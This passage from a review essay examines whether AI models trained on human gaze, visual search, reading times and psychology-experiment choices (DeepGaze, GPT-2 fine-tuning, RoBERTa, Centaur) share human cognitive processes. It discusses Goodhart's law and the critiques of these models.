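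Lengthening the model's fixations is presented as an experiment that would be difficult or impossible with people, since forcing someone to hold a fixation would change their viewing behaviour. That also means there is no human result to compare it with. The model learned from fixations whose length nobody controlled, and people may look longer at complicated objects and also move on from them less predictably. If so, the model would make a less certain prediction after a long fixation even if lengthening the fixation would have no such effect on a person.

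In visual search, the model scored 4.23 bits when the object people were looking for was in the picture and 2.29 when it was absent. Part of the higher score may come from telling the model how many fixations the person made. Its instructions name the object and, in the example Agrawal and colleagues give, also specify "exactly 2 fixation points", because that person stopped after two. A model could learn that a short search usually ends on the target.

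A match between DeepGaze3.5-VL and human scanpaths belongs in the first row of the odds table, because the model was fine-tuned solely to match them. The argument from hard tasks also gives little support for a shared process, since the model's task was to predict gaze, while the people were using their eyes to find out what was in a picture. Agrawal and colleagues accept that the model does not reveal the mechanisms behind human gaze without further analysis. They suggest using it to find regularities that researchers could build into explicit models of eye movements, as others have done with earlier versions of DeepGaze. This would be useful even if the network's steps were nothing like a person's.

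### Searching for a yellow square

Zhang and colleagues asked 1,250 people and three lightweight AI models from Google whether pictures contained a plain yellow square or, in three-dimensional scenes, a plain yellow cube. The pictures contained between 4 and 256 objects, and half included the target. The 18 conditions covered nine kinds of search, each in a flat and a three-dimensional version. The researchers accessed the models in August 2025 and had not trained them on the human results.

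In the easiest searches, the target was the only yellow object. People found it quickly no matter how many other objects there were, and the models made errors on fewer than 5% of trials. Searches were harder when people and models had to combine features, for example to find a yellow square among yellow circles and blue squares. Across the 18 conditions, the models' error rates had a rank correlation of 0.82 with people's error rates and 0.91 with people's response times.

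These correlations are high, but they measure only whether people and models rank the conditions in a similar order. Suppose the six colour searches were easiest for both, the four shape searches harder and the other eight hardest. The expected correlation would be 0.87 even if the rankings within these groups were unrelated. Almost any system that has more trouble telling similar objects apart would be expected to produce a similar ranking. Zhang and colleagues attribute the correlation to features of the pictures that make the task objectively difficult. A rival process would probably have passed this test too, so the match should barely change the odds that people and models share a process.

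The more specific comparisons gave different results. In the hardest three-dimensional search, the models missed up to 79% of the targets but were almost always right when there was no target. In the search for a plain square among textured ones, they missed about half of the targets in the largest displays and almost never reported a target that was not there. With yellow circles and blue squares, the models showed the opposite bias. They missed at most 9% of the targets, but in the largest displays they reported a target in more than half of the pictures that had none.

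People did not show these extreme biases. In all but the easiest searches, they were slower and more accurate when the target was absent than when it was present. The overall error rate does not show this difference, because a model that always answers "absent" gets half the trials wrong, as does a person who guesses.

Another comparison is close to the controlled experiments that Bowers and colleagues want. People and models searched for a yellow square in displays of 128 objects. In one display, the other objects were 64 yellow circles and 63 blue squares. In the second, they were 42 yellow circles, 43 blue squares and 42 blue circles. The second display has more kinds of object, but people found it easier. Zhang and colleagues think that people ignored everything blue and searched only the yellow objects, of which there were 65 in the first display and 43 in the second. The second display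 was harder for the models, which suggests that they did not use this shortcut.

The target's position also affected people's performance but had little effect on the models' error rates, as one would expect from systems that receive the whole picture at once and do not need eye movements. People did better when the target was near the middle, where they had been looking when the picture appeared, and worse when it was on the left.

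These differences are fairly strong evidence that these models do not share the human search process, but some of the differences may have other causes. People learned after every trial whether they had been right, so they could correct a tendency to say "absent" too often, whereas the models received no feedback. The models also had to answer at once, without written reasoning or enlarging part of the picture, so they could not spend longer on a difficult display as people did.

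It is also uncertain what process the models would have to share. People need more time for larger displays, and psychologists long took this as a sign that people check objects one by one. Zhang and colleagues note that processing all the objects at once, but with limited capacity, could also explain the extra time.

Much more capable models have appeared since August 2025, and some may make hardly any errors on these displays. Their error rates would then stop resembling people's, even if they had come to search more like people. To compare them with people, researchers would need another measure, such as how much reasoning a model writes before it answers. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Wick that used this measure and found a similar reversal between displays with and without a target. Researchers would still need to test whether the amount of reasoning reflects the effort of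 the search, as response time is meant to in people.

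## What happens when reading times become the training target

Reading times measure how many milliseconds a person spends on each word. Researchers long used them only to test language models, whose predictions matched them fairly well without any training on them. Training a model on reading times improves the match, but it also makes the match weaker evidence that the model captures human cognition.

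### Goodhart's law

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart wrote, about monetary policy, that a statistical pattern tends to break down once the authorities try to use it for control. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) credits Keith Hoskin with rewording the remark and Marilyn Strathern with popularising the now familiar version, that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways this breakdown can happen.

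A regressional effect comes from choosing by a noisy measure. Suppose a laboratory scores 50 language models on how well they match the reading times of a few dozen people, and keeps the best one. That model is probably good, but chance probably also raised its score with those particular people. If chance makes scores vary as much as true quality does, a model that scores two points above average will typically be only one point better than average. Choosing by score is still better than choosing at random. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of picking basketball players by height alone.

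An extremal effect appears when choosing by a measure leads outside the range in which the measure worked. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge whose readings are a good guide to damage in ordinary weather but are too low in a hurricane, when the wind exceeds what the instrument can handle.

Both effects can arise when people only choose among things that already exist. A causal effect requires someone to intervene. For example, test scores reflect what pupils have learned until a teacher alters the scores, and then they rise without any learning. Training is also an intervention, because it changes a model until a number improves. The quality behind the number may not improve with it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives an example in which training on a learned reward produces longer answers that are no better.

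Adversarial effects involve people whose goals differ from those of whoever set the target. In a story about colonial India, the authorities paid for dead cobras and people began to breed them. A language model has no such stake in its reading-time score, but training can still raise that score through loopholes that nobody intended.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that optimising a measure too far can be either useless or harmful, depending on how the gaps between the measure and the goal are distributed. Harm is more likely when very large gaps are not especially rare.

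### An average that favours the wrong model

An average can also mislead without noise or cheating. Suppose a researcher has reading times for 100 words, 95 from ordinary sentences and five from sentences that readers first misinterpret and then have to reinterpret. Model B works out the grammatical structure of a sentence as it goes along, and model A does not.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
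| Error on each of the 95 ordinary words | 10 ms | 20 ms |
| Error on each of the 5 other words | 60 ms | 10 ms |
| Mean squared error | 275 | 385 |

For model A, the mean squared error is (95 × 10² + 5 × 60²) / 100 = 275. For model B, it is (95 × 20² + 5 × 10²) / 100 = 385. A has the lower error, although it misses the mechanism that the five words reveal. With eight such words out of 100 instead of five, B would have the lower error, at 376 to A's 380. The ranking therefore depends on how often the text misleads readers, and most text seldom does. Training a model to lower this average would push it towards A.

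### Surprisal theory

To train a language model on reading times, researchers need a link between its output, which is a set of probabilities, and milliseconds. Surprisal theory, which John Hale proposed in 2001 and Roger Levy developed in 2008, provides one. The surprisal of a word is

surprisal = −log₂ p(word | earlier words)

A word with a probability of 1/2 has a surprisal of 1 bit, and one with a probability of 1/1,024 has a surprisal of 10 bits. According to the theory, each extra bit adds the same amount of reading time.

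Levy's justification is that a word's surprisal equals how much the word changes the reader's beliefs about the sentence, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the beliefs after the word and those before it. A predictable word therefore changes those beliefs little. The theory belongs to Marr's computational level because it relates reading time to probabilities without specifying the steps a reader takes to arrive at them.

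The theory concerns the reader's own probabilities, which nobody can observe. Researchers can estimate them by asking people to guess the next word and counting the answers, but this fails for unlikely words. Yoshida, Isono and colleagues (2026) point out in *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects* that, under the theory, the difference between probabilities of 0.0001 and 0.0099 matters as much as that between 0.01 and 0.99. Estimating a probability as low as 0.0001 would take many thousands of guesses per word. Researchers therefore use a language model's probabilities instead.

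To measure how good the substitute is, they predict reading times twice, once from each word's length and frequency and once with surprisal added. The measure of fit is the average improvement in the log-likelihood of the recorded times when surprisal is added. Both predictions include length and frequency so that a model doesn't get credit for long, rare words taking longer to read.

### Fine-tuning GPT-2 on reading times

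Kiegeland, Wilcox and colleagues (2024), in *Reverse-Engineering the Reader*, turned this test into a training target. Their method puts the whole regression inside the loss:

1. The language model computes the surprisal of each word in a text that people have read.
2. A linear regression predicts the recorded reading times from surprisal, word frequency and word length. A formula gives the best weights directly: β = (XᵀX + ρI)⁻¹Xᵀψ, where X holds the predictors for each word, ψ holds the reading times, I is the identity matrix and ρ is a tiny constant that ensures the calculation has an answer.
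3. The loss is the mean squared difference between the predicted and the recorded times.
4. Training traces this error back through the regression and adjusts the language model's parameters to reduce it.

The language model outputs only word probabilities, and a linear formula uses them to predict reading times. Training adjusts the probabilities so that these predictions become more accurate.

Nothing in this loss rewards the model for predicting text, so Kiegeland and colleagues also tried adding a penalty for moving away from the original model:

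loss = mean squared error + λ × D(original ‖ fine-tuned)

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models' probabilities for the next word, averaged over contexts. A higher λ limits how far the model moves towards the human signal, the opposite of its effect in the gaze studies. The researchers used values of 0, 5, 50 and 500, which are large because reading-time errors in squared milliseconds are large numbers.

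They fine-tuned the 117-, 345- and 762-million-parameter versions of GPT-2, a language model OpenAI released in 2019. The reading times came from three English eye-tracking collections: Dundee (newspaper articles), Provo (mixed short passages) and ZuCo (Wikipedia articles and film reviews). The main target was gaze duration, the total time a reader's eyes rest on a word before they first leave it. They trained each model on one collection at a time and tested it on held-out text from all three, giving nine combinations per model and 27 in all.

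Without the penalty, the fit measure rose in all 27 cases, by between 2% and 81%. The gains were usually largest when the training and test texts came from the same collection. Models trained on ZuCo and tested on Provo gained only 2–6%. Even the largest gain was small in absolute terms. For the largest GPT-2 on ZuCo, the measure rose from 0.0117 to 0.0212. This means that adding surprisal to the regression made a typical recorded time 1.2% more probable before the training and 2.1% more probable after it.

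The way Kiegeland and colleagues report these gains adds a regressional effect. They tested each model on the held-out text every 50 steps and compared the best result with the starting point. Over 100 tests, the best result will often beat the starting point by luck.

In an appendix experiment, the researchers replaced the training times with random numbers that had the same mean and spread. Fit to real reading times then tended to worsen during training, and the best point in each run was only 0–9% above the start. Real reading times produced a larger gain than random numbers in 26 of the 27 cases, so luck and fine-tuning itself can't explain most of the improvement.

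The control with random reading times does not rule out that a model could improve its score without predicting words any more like a person. Random times remove every pattern from the data, including the tendency of long and rare words to take longer to read. The regression models this tendency only as a straight line. If, for example, each extra letter adds more time in a long word than in a short one, a model could improve its score by building that curve into its surprisals. A stricter control would shuffle the real times among words of similar length and frequency. During training, the regression's weight on surprisal tended to rise and its weight on length tended to fall, which is at least consistent with surprisal accounting for some of the effect of length.

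### What the model lost

The models got worse at predicting text. Perplexity, in effect the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between, generally rose as the fit to reading times improved. Accuracy also fell slightly on a test of predicting the last word of a story and on BLiMP, which tests whether a model gives a grammatical sentence a higher probability than a nearly identical ungrammatical one. The models' writing became more repetitive. When the smallest GPT-2 continued news articles, the share of distinct words in its text fell from 82.5% to 72.2% after training on Provo.

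With the penalty at λ = 500, perplexity rose less, grammatical accuracy fell less, and the gains in fit shrank to between 3% and 41%. The penalty did not prevent the repetition, and the smallest GPT-2's share of distinct words after training on Provo was lower still, at 69.5%.

Large language models have processed far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, and they predict some words, such as rare names, better than people can. A model that predicted text as people do should therefore have a higher perplexity than a large model trained only to predict text, so higher perplexity is not necessarily a failure. But adding random errors to a model's probabilities would also raise its perplexity, so the increase does not show that the model has become more human.

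The drop in grammatical accuracy is harder to justify because people prefer the grammatical sentences in these pairs, so training on a human signal made the models less like people in this respect. The likely cause is forgetting, since the training texts contained only about 1,100 to 21,000 words and the training objective did not reward the models for keeping what they had learned about grammar.

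Kiegeland and colleagues start from the idea that a model that predicts reading times better will more closely resemble the reader's internal language model. But reading times constrain that resemblance only weakly. GPT-2 spreads its probability over about 50,000 possible next tokens (words or parts of words), while a word's surprisal depends only on the probability the model gave that word. Two models could assign the same surprisal to every word in a text yet distribute the remaining probability very differently among the alternatives.

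### Why better language models can fit reading times worse

In 2020, language models that predicted text better also seemed to predict reading times better. Wilcox, Gauthier and colleagues (2020), in *On the Predictive Power of Neural Language Models*, tested more than two dozen models and found that those with lower perplexity generally fitted reading times better. They also gave the models 34 grammar tests. Among models with similar perplexity, those that scored higher on these tests did not fit reading times significantly better.

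Among later models, lower perplexity no longer meant a better fit to reading times. Michaelov and Levy (2026), in *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*, review evidence that the fit improves until a model has trained on about two billion words and then declines, and that larger models fit worse than smaller ones. Before fine-tuning, Kiegeland and colleagues' smallest GPT-2 also fit the Dundee data better than their largest, with fit measures of 0.0078 and 0.0063. Low perplexity was a reasonable proxy for human-like reading among the models of 2020, but anyone who kept choosing models by it would have run into an extremal Goodhart effect.

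Michaelov and Levy propose that reading times mostly reflect simple statistics of short runs of words, called n-grams. Two-word (bigram) statistics, for example, give the probability of a word based only on the word before it, so "York" is likely after "New" whatever the sentence is about. As a language model trains, its predictions first resemble single-word frequencies, then two-word and three-word statistics in turn, and later depend on longer stretches of text. If reading times follow n-gram statistics, a model should fit them best partway through training.

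The researchers compared three families of models, at many stages of training, with two sets of eye-tracking data. The more closely a model's surprisals followed bigram surprisals, the more closely they followed the time readers spent on a word before first leaving it. The correlation between these two kinds of agreement was at least 0.967 for every family and dataset. Part of this is expected, because a network at the very start of training matches neither bigrams nor reading times. More informative evidence comes from one family that the researchers examined closely, in which the fit to reading times was usually best at about the point where the model most resembled n-grams, and fell as the resemblance faded. Word length may account for some of the agreement, because frequent words tend to be short and the analysis used plain correlations, which don't control for length.

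Michaelov and Levy attribute the result to timing. Readers usually leave a word within 250 milliseconds, and the eyes need 110 to 150 milliseconds of that to prepare the movement. So readers often decide to move on before the brain has fully worked the preceding words into the meaning of the sentence. *Probing for Reading Times* (2026) reports a result that fits this account. The early layers of language models predicted how long the first fixation on a word lasted, and how long the eyes stayed before leaving it, better than surprisal did, but surprisal better predicted total reading time, which includes later returns to the word.

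Michaelov and Levy accept that relations between distant words affect reading, and they do not claim that people understand sentences with n-grams. They also note that larger models trained on more data predict some other measures of language processing better. But natural texts contain few places where relations between distant words would visibly slow reading, as in the 100-word example. Training a model on ordinary reading times may therefore reward it more for following local word statistics than for handling sentence structure as people do.

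Making a language model process text more as people do can worsen its predictions of reading times. *Human-like fleeting memory improves language learning but impairs reading time prediction* (2025) describes language models whose memory for earlier words fades, as people's does. These models learned language better than ordinary models, but their surprisals predicted reading times less well.

### Sentences that mislead the reader

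A garden-path sentence leads readers to a wrong interpretation. Timkey, Dillon and Linzen (2026), in *Why are language models less surprised than humans?*, give the example "The girl fed the lamb was upset because she asked for beef." Most readers assume that the girl is feeding a lamb. At "was" they discover that someone has fed lamb to the girl. Adding "who was" after "girl" removes the ambiguity, so comparing the two versions isolates the difficulty caused by the wrong interpretation.

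The 2,000 participants in an experiment by Huang and colleagues took over 300 milliseconds longer to read "was" and the next two words, or their equivalents, when a sentence of this type was ambiguous. The surprisal of those words under GPT-2 was about 4 bits higher in the ambiguous version. In the experiment's ordinary sentences, each bit added about 2 milliseconds, so surprisal predicts a delay of about 8 milliseconds, nearly 40 times too small. At that rate, a 300-millisecond delay would require 150 extra bits, making the three words together about 10⁴⁵ times less probable. Separating out the part of surprisal that comes from sentence structure still leaves the predicted delay too small, as *Syntactic Surprisal From Neural Models Predicts, But Underestimates, Human Processing Difficulty* (2022) had already found.

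Either reading difficulty depends on more than surprisal, or language models have different expectations from people. Timkey and colleagues tested one version of the second explanation, in which readers keep only a few interpretations of a sentence in mind, while language models in effect keep many and so still have the correct one available when "was" arrives. They used networks that build explicit grammatical structures as they predict words, and varied the number of structures kept at each word from 1 to 1,000.

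Keeping between 2 and 10 structures generally produced the largest predicted delays, but these were still far too small. Even when the researchers removed every structure that fitted the correct interpretation, the predicted delays were orders of magnitude too small. The networks gave "was" too high a probability even where it made the sentence ungrammatical. Timkey and colleagues conclude that readers probably do something extra when an interpretation fails, such as going back and rebuilding it.

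The same experiment shows that the conflict in the 100-word example occurs in practice. Networks that kept more structures fitted the ordinary sentences better, and most of the improvement came by about 25 structures. A researcher who chose the number of structures by fit to ordinary text would get a network that predicted smaller delays on garden-path sentences, and so did worse on the sentences that reveal how readers recover from a mistake.

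The choice of reading measure matters too. Timkey and colleagues cite a 2025 eye-tracking study in which surprisal could explain the delay when readers carried straight on, but badly underestimated how often they looked back at earlier words. Gaze duration, the main target in Kiegeland and colleagues' training, covers only the time until the eyes leave a word, so it excludes the time readers spend looking back.

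### Training on the misleading sentences themselves

If ordinary text contains too few garden-path sentences, the obvious remedy is to train on them. Yoshida and colleagues trained the same three sizes of GPT-2 this way, using an adapted version of Kiegeland and colleagues' method and the data from Huang and colleagues' experiment. They tested each model on sentences whose ambiguous verbs and critical words were absent from its training set, and repeated the procedure 23 times with different sentences held out.

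Yoshida and colleagues' preliminary runs produced a clear case of Goodhart's law. Their method uses the words outside the critical region to estimate how many milliseconds of reading time each bit of surprisal adds, then applies that rate to the critical words. Training could therefore lower the error without making the critical words any less expected, because reducing the surprisal of the other words raised the rate. Suppose easy and hard ordinary words differ by 20 milliseconds and 10 bits, a rate of 2 milliseconds per bit. If training shrinks the 10-bit difference to 1 bit, the rate becomes 20, and a 4-bit difference at the critical word now predicts a delay of 80 milliseconds instead of 8. The rate was meant to describe ordinary reading, but training could change it to improve the score. Yoshida and colleagues added a penalty for moving the rate and the other regression weights away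 from their original values.

With the penalty in place, the smallest GPT-2 improved greatly on the held-out sentences. The table shows how much of the human delay it predicted at the word after the one that resolves the ambiguity:

| Type of sentence | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| The girl fed the lamb remained calm | 7% | 73% |
| The girl found the lamb remained calm | 19% | 83% |
| When the girl attacked the lamb remained calm | 15% | 73% |

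The model also fitted reading times for ordinary text better than before, so the two goals did not conflict here. The drawbacks resembled those in Kiegeland and colleagues' experiments. Perplexity rose from 53 to 80 on one collection of stories, and accuracy on BLiMP fell from 82% to 80%.

Training on one type of sentence also improved the model's predictions for the others. After training only on the first type, the model predicted a delay of 51.5 milliseconds for the second, up from 9.6, and 48.9 for the third, up from 18.1. Yoshida and colleagues take this as a sign that the model learned a general mechanism behind garden-path effects. A simpler explanation is possible. In all three types, a verb such as "remained" follows a noun that the reader has taken to be the object of an earlier verb. A model that learned to treat such a verb as less likely would improve on all three without revising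 an interpretation as people do.

The method worked poorly on one kind of sentence. People read "attacked" more slowly in "the reporter that the senator attacked" than in "the reporter that attacked the senator". Many psychologists attribute this delay to the effort of remembering the reporter. Fine-tuning on such sentences captured at most 22% of the delay and usually worsened the fit to ordinary text. Yoshida and colleagues see this as evidence that their method can't imitate every pattern, though they leave open whether more data would change the result.

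Yoshida and colleagues have shown that a language model can be built whose surprisals account for most of the garden-path effect. Several researchers had argued that surprisal cannot explain the effect, because it failed to do so in every model they tried. Yoshida and colleagues also warn that if fine-tuning can produce probabilities that fit almost any reading times, no result could count against surprisal theory, which requires only that some set of probabilities predicts those times. Orr and colleagues make a similar complaint about models trained on human choices.

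Yoshida and colleagues suggest two ways to make the theory testable again. Researchers could restrict how the probabilities arise, for example by allowing only models trained on about as much language as a person encounters. Or they could require that the reader's mind represent the competing interpretations with the probabilities the theory assigns, and look for evidence of this in the brain. Under the first approach, a model fine-tuned on reading times might not count as support for surprisal theory, however well it predicted them.

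### Reading times as an extra task for a language encoder

Other researchers use reading times directly, without a theory such as surprisal, in the hope of building better or more transparent language software. In *From Human Reading to NLM Understanding*, Dini, Domenichelli and colleagues (2025) trained RoBERTa to predict five eye-movement measures for each word, including the length of the first fixation and the total reading time. RoBERTa is an encoder, a network that turns a whole text into numbers for tasks such as classifying it. The data came from 12 people who had read an Agatha Christie novel, and the researchers trained separate models for each reader instead of averaging their data.

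They then compared several ways of combining this training with ten language tasks, such as judging whether a sentence is grammatical or whether two sentences mean the same thing. The table shows the average task score, where 1 is perfect, and the correlation in the network's last layer between its attention to each word and the reader's total reading time:

| Training | Task score | Correlation with reading time |
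|---|---|---|
| Language task only | 0.83 | 0.08 |
| Eye movements first, then the task | 0.82 | 0.13 |
| Eye movements and the task in alternation | 0.81 | 0.24 |
| Eye movements first, then only the final classifier on the task | 0.50 | 0.29 |

Training on eye-movement data brought the network's attention closer to human reading but did not improve its average task score. When training on the task could change the whole network, the average score fell only slightly, though scores on some tasks fell further. On one test of whether a sentence follows from another, accuracy fell from 77% to 70% when the eye-movement training came first. When the researchers froze everything except the final classifier after the eye-movement training, the network kept the closest match to reading times but could hardly adapt to the tasks.

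The rise in correlation also needs careful interpretation. Dini and colleagues used the absolute values of the correlations, so a network that gave the least attention to the words people read longest would also have scored well. They compared their models with the original network and with networks trained only on the tasks, but not with one trained on reading times shuffled among words of similar length. Almost every reader takes longer on long words, so a network could raise its score by attending more to those words, without tracking which words a particular reader found difficult.

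## Centaur, a language model trained on choices from 160 psychology experiments

Binz, Akata and colleagues (2025), in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition*, applied the same kind of training beyond reading, to choices from 160 psychology experiments. The resulting language model, Centaur, predicts what people do in gambling, memory, learning and planning tasks. Other researchers soon found experiments in which it behaves quite unlike a person, and they disagree about whether predicting choices this well helps explain them.

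### How the researchers built Centaur

Binz and colleagues first assembled a dataset called Psych-101, with 10.7 million choices by 60,092 people. They wrote out each experiment by hand as text. Each participant has one document, with the instructions followed by every trial of that person's session in order. In one experiment, people learn which trees grow best in two gardens. The text for each trial describes a tree, the key the person pressed to plant or reject it, and the points earned.

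They then fine-tuned Llama 3.1, a language model from Meta with 70 billion parameters. They left those parameters alone and trained small additions to them, called low-rank adapters. Where a layer of Llama turns its input X into XW, the adapted layer computes

Y = XW + αXL₁L₂

W is the original grid of numbers, α sets the strength of the addition, and L₁ and L₂ are two narrow grids that training adjusts. Binz and colleagues made these grids 8 numbers wide. If W has 8,192 rows and 8,192 columns, it contains 67 million numbers, while L₁ and L₂ together contain about 131,000. The adapters added about 105 million parameters to Llama, or 0.15% of its size.

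Centaur's training used the standard loss for predicting text, but counted only the words that recorded a participant's response. The training target was therefore the choice the participant made, even when another choice would have been better.

### New people, new stories and new tasks

Binz and colleagues kept 10% of the participants in each experiment out of the training data. They scored predictions for these people by the average negative log-likelihood, which is low when a model gives a high probability to the choices people made. Guessing between two options scores 0.69. They compared Centaur with the original Llama and with 14 existing models, most of them designed by psychologists for particular kinds of task:

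| Test | Centaur | Llama | Psychologists' model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New people, familiar experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Familiar task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Familiar task with a third option | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

A score of 0.44 means Centaur typically gave a person's actual choice a probability of 64%, compared with 57% for the psychologists' models. Centaur did better than those models in all but one of the experiments where the researchers compared them.

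The new story is a version of the two-step task, a much-studied problem. In the usual version, a player chooses one of two spaceships, each of which usually flies to its own planet but sometimes goes to the other planet. On arrival, the player chooses an alien who may have treasure. Psych-101 includes the spaceship version but not one with magic carpets, and Centaur still predicted people's choices in the magic carpet version well. The third row of the table is from a task where people choose among three options with uncertain rewards. Psych-101 has similar tasks with two options and with more than three, but none with exactly three. The researchers deliberately left all logical reasoning tasks out of the training data.

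The psychologists' model in the third row was hardly better than guessing, which scores 1.10 with three options. The researchers had fitted that model to a two-option task. The main comparison also favours Centaur because the researchers fitted each psychologists' model with one set of parameters for everybody, so it could not adjust to a participant who was unusually cautious or quick to learn. Centaur receives the participant's whole session up to that point and can pick up such traits from it. When the researchers tested Centaur without the earlier trials in two experiments, on gambles and on choosing between sooner and later rewards, it only matched the psychologists' models.

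Musslick (2025) points out that a model can predict each of a person's responses from their previous ones and still fail to produce plausible behaviour by itself. Binz and colleagues tested for this by having Centaur complete three tasks using its own earlier choices instead of a person's. In a task with two uncertain options, it earned an average of 54.1 points, compared with 52.8 for people. In the two-step task, it reproduced the range of human strategies. Some players choose the same ship again if it led to treasure. Others consider where each ship usually goes, so if they find treasure on a planet their ship rarely visits, they switch to the ship that usually goes there.

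In the third task, participants predicted another player's moves in economic games. The other player was either a person or an artificial agent whose choices had matching statistics, and participants predicted the person better. So did Centaur, which correctly predicted 64% of the human responses and 35% of the artificial ones. Binz and colleagues take this as confirmation that Centaur fails to predict non-human behaviour. Centaur's result matches the human one well, but it does not address the complaint from Orr and colleagues that such a network could learn impossible human data as readily as real data. A test would be to fine-tune a copy of Llama on the artificial agent's choices, or on data showing memory that no person could have, and check whether it learned them less well than real human data.

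### What Binz and colleagues claim

Centaur's developers say that it can "predict and simulate human behaviour in any experiment expressible in natural language". They call it a foundation model of human cognition, meaning a general model that others can adapt to many uses, but they do not call it a theory. They consider a model that predicts behaviour in every domain an important step towards a unified theory of cognition, and they leave turning Centaur into such a theory to future work. According to Orr and colleagues, a 2024 preprint presented Centaur as the first true unified model of human cognition, and the published article tempered that claim.

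One clear counterexample refutes a claim about "any experiment". Deciding whether Centaur is a step towards a theory is harder, because a model can fail in some experiments and still help psychologists understand others.

### Memory span, reaction times and reworded scenarios

Bowers, who had called for controlled tests of vision models, ran such tests on Centaur with his colleagues. The University of Bristol's *Professor Jeffery Bowers Calls New AI Model of Human Mind 'Absurd'* reports that Centaur's short-term memory and reaction times differed considerably from those of people. ArnoldIT's *the human mind in software it is alive* (2025), a blog post that quotes a press report, says Centaur could recall up to 256 digits, whereas people commonly manage about seven.

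The likely reason is that the digits stay in Centaur's input, so it can copy them without remembering anything. This is strong evidence against a shared process for short-term memory, because a model with anything like human limits would have failed long before the 256th digit. It also contradicts the claim that Centaur can predict human behaviour in any experiment that can be expressed in words, since a list of digits is easy to express that way. In *Centaur: A model without a theory*, Bowers, Puebla and colleagues (2025) nevertheless regard Psych-101 as a valuable resource for training and testing language models.

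Reaction times raise a different problem. Orr and colleagues describe an experiment in which people had to press a key when they saw one colour and do nothing when they saw another. The transcript states which colour appeared and, if the person responded, how long they took, such as 753 milliseconds. Centaur predicts this time as text, so the number is unrelated to how long its own computation took. The people in the experiment saw colours on a screen and had to stop themselves from pressing a key. Orr and colleagues point out that nobody has tested whether people behave the same way when given the written version.

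Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, tested whether models respond to meaning or to wording. They took 30 short descriptions of good or bad behaviour and changed a few words in each so that the meaning changed a lot. For example, a campaign to release wrongfully convicted prisoners became one to release rightfully convicted prisoners. A group of 374 people rated either the original or the reworded versions from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical), and several models rated both:

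| Rater | Average change after rewording | Correlation with people, original | Correlation with people, reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2.20 | – | – |
| Centaur | 1.25 | 0.99 | 0.61 |
| Llama | 1.18 | 0.99 | 0.64 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.42 | 0.99 | 0.53 |

All the models agreed almost perfectly with people on the original descriptions, but only moderately on the reworded ones. Training on millions of human choices seems to have made no difference here, since Centaur did no better than the Llama model it was built on.

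Schröder and colleagues chose changes that would expose a model that relies on wording, so 30 such cases can't show how often Centaur makes mistakes in ordinary use. People disagreed more about the reworded descriptions than about the originals. Their average rating for the campaign to free the rightfully convicted was −1.35, but the standard deviation was 2.93, so many people must have approved of it. Some of the mismatch may therefore come from comparing a model's typical answer with the average of a divided group. The correlation between ratings of the original and reworded versions was 0.54 for people and 0.83 for Centaur, but this difference was not significant after correction for multiple tests. A separate analysis found that rewording affected people and Centaur differently (p = 0.003).

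### Removing parts of the prompt

A model could predict choices well without using any information about the task. Many people repeat their last choice or alternate between two keys, and a model that learned only these habits would beat guessing. *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks* (Xie and Zhu, 2025) raised this possibility, and *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?* (Liu and Ding, 2025) tested it on the four tasks that Centaur had predicted best.

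Liu and Ding tested Centaur with the instructions removed, with everything removed except the participant's earlier key presses, and with the instructions replaced by an order always to answer "J". Its predictions got worse in every case. But it still predicted people better than the psychologists' models did on all four tasks when the instructions were missing or misleading, and on two of the four when it had only the key presses. Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur does not truly understand instructions and relies on superficial statistical cues.

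The result with key presses alone does show that habits account for much of Centaur's success on some tasks. The other two results are weaker evidence. In the garden task, the descriptions of trees and points largely reveal what the participant is trying to do, so a reader could work out the task without the instructions. The test with the misleading order is weaker still, because the transcript after the order shows a person pressing various keys, as people did under the real instructions. Liu and Ding expected a model that understood the order to answer "J" every time, but Centaur had been trained to predict the participant's choices, and this participant was plainly not following the order.

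Nick Oh and Fernand Gobet ran a much broader test for *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour* (2026). They fine-tuned smaller language models on Psych-101 in much the same way as Centaur, and removed information from the prompts in stages. For each stage they calculated how much of the model's advantage over guessing remained:

R = (ln k − score with the changed prompt) / (ln k − score with the full prompt)

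Here k is the number of possible responses, and ln k is the score for guessing. R is 1 if the change does no harm and 0 if the model does no better than chance. The averages for eight models and 27 experiments were:

| Prompt | R |
|---|---|
| Complete | 1.00 |
| Without instructions | 0.84 |
| Same layout, but with what people saw and earned replaced by phrases such as "some points" | −0.12 |
| Earlier choices only | −0.26 |

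In the last two stages, a minimal description of the possible responses replaced the instructions. Oh and Gobet found, as Liu and Ding did, that removing the instructions did fairly little harm. Most of the loss, 75.7%, came from hiding what participants had seen and what had happened after each choice. A model that relied only on habits, or on the layout of the text, would have lost little when that information was hidden.

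Random guessing scores zero even when only a person's earlier choices are known, so a model that scores below zero is making confident mistakes. Its training included no prompts like these, and some of the drop may come from their unfamiliarity rather than from the missing information. A model trained from the start on earlier choices alone would show how much those choices can predict. Oh and Gobet tested their own models, of up to 14 billion parameters, rather than Centaur itself. Their results show that models trained this way normally use the content of the task, but not that earlier choices are of little value.

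Oh and Gobet also tested whether the order of earlier trials affects the models' predictions only when it should. In one experiment, people repeatedly picked the odd one out of three objects, and the trials were unrelated. Shuffling the earlier trials hardly changed the fine-tuned models' predictions. Shuffling did change the predictions in another experiment, where people chose between sooner and later rewards and each offer depended on the previous answer. This difference is hard to explain if the models look only for runs and alternations, although Oh and Gobet used just one experiment of each kind.

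### What a larger model adds

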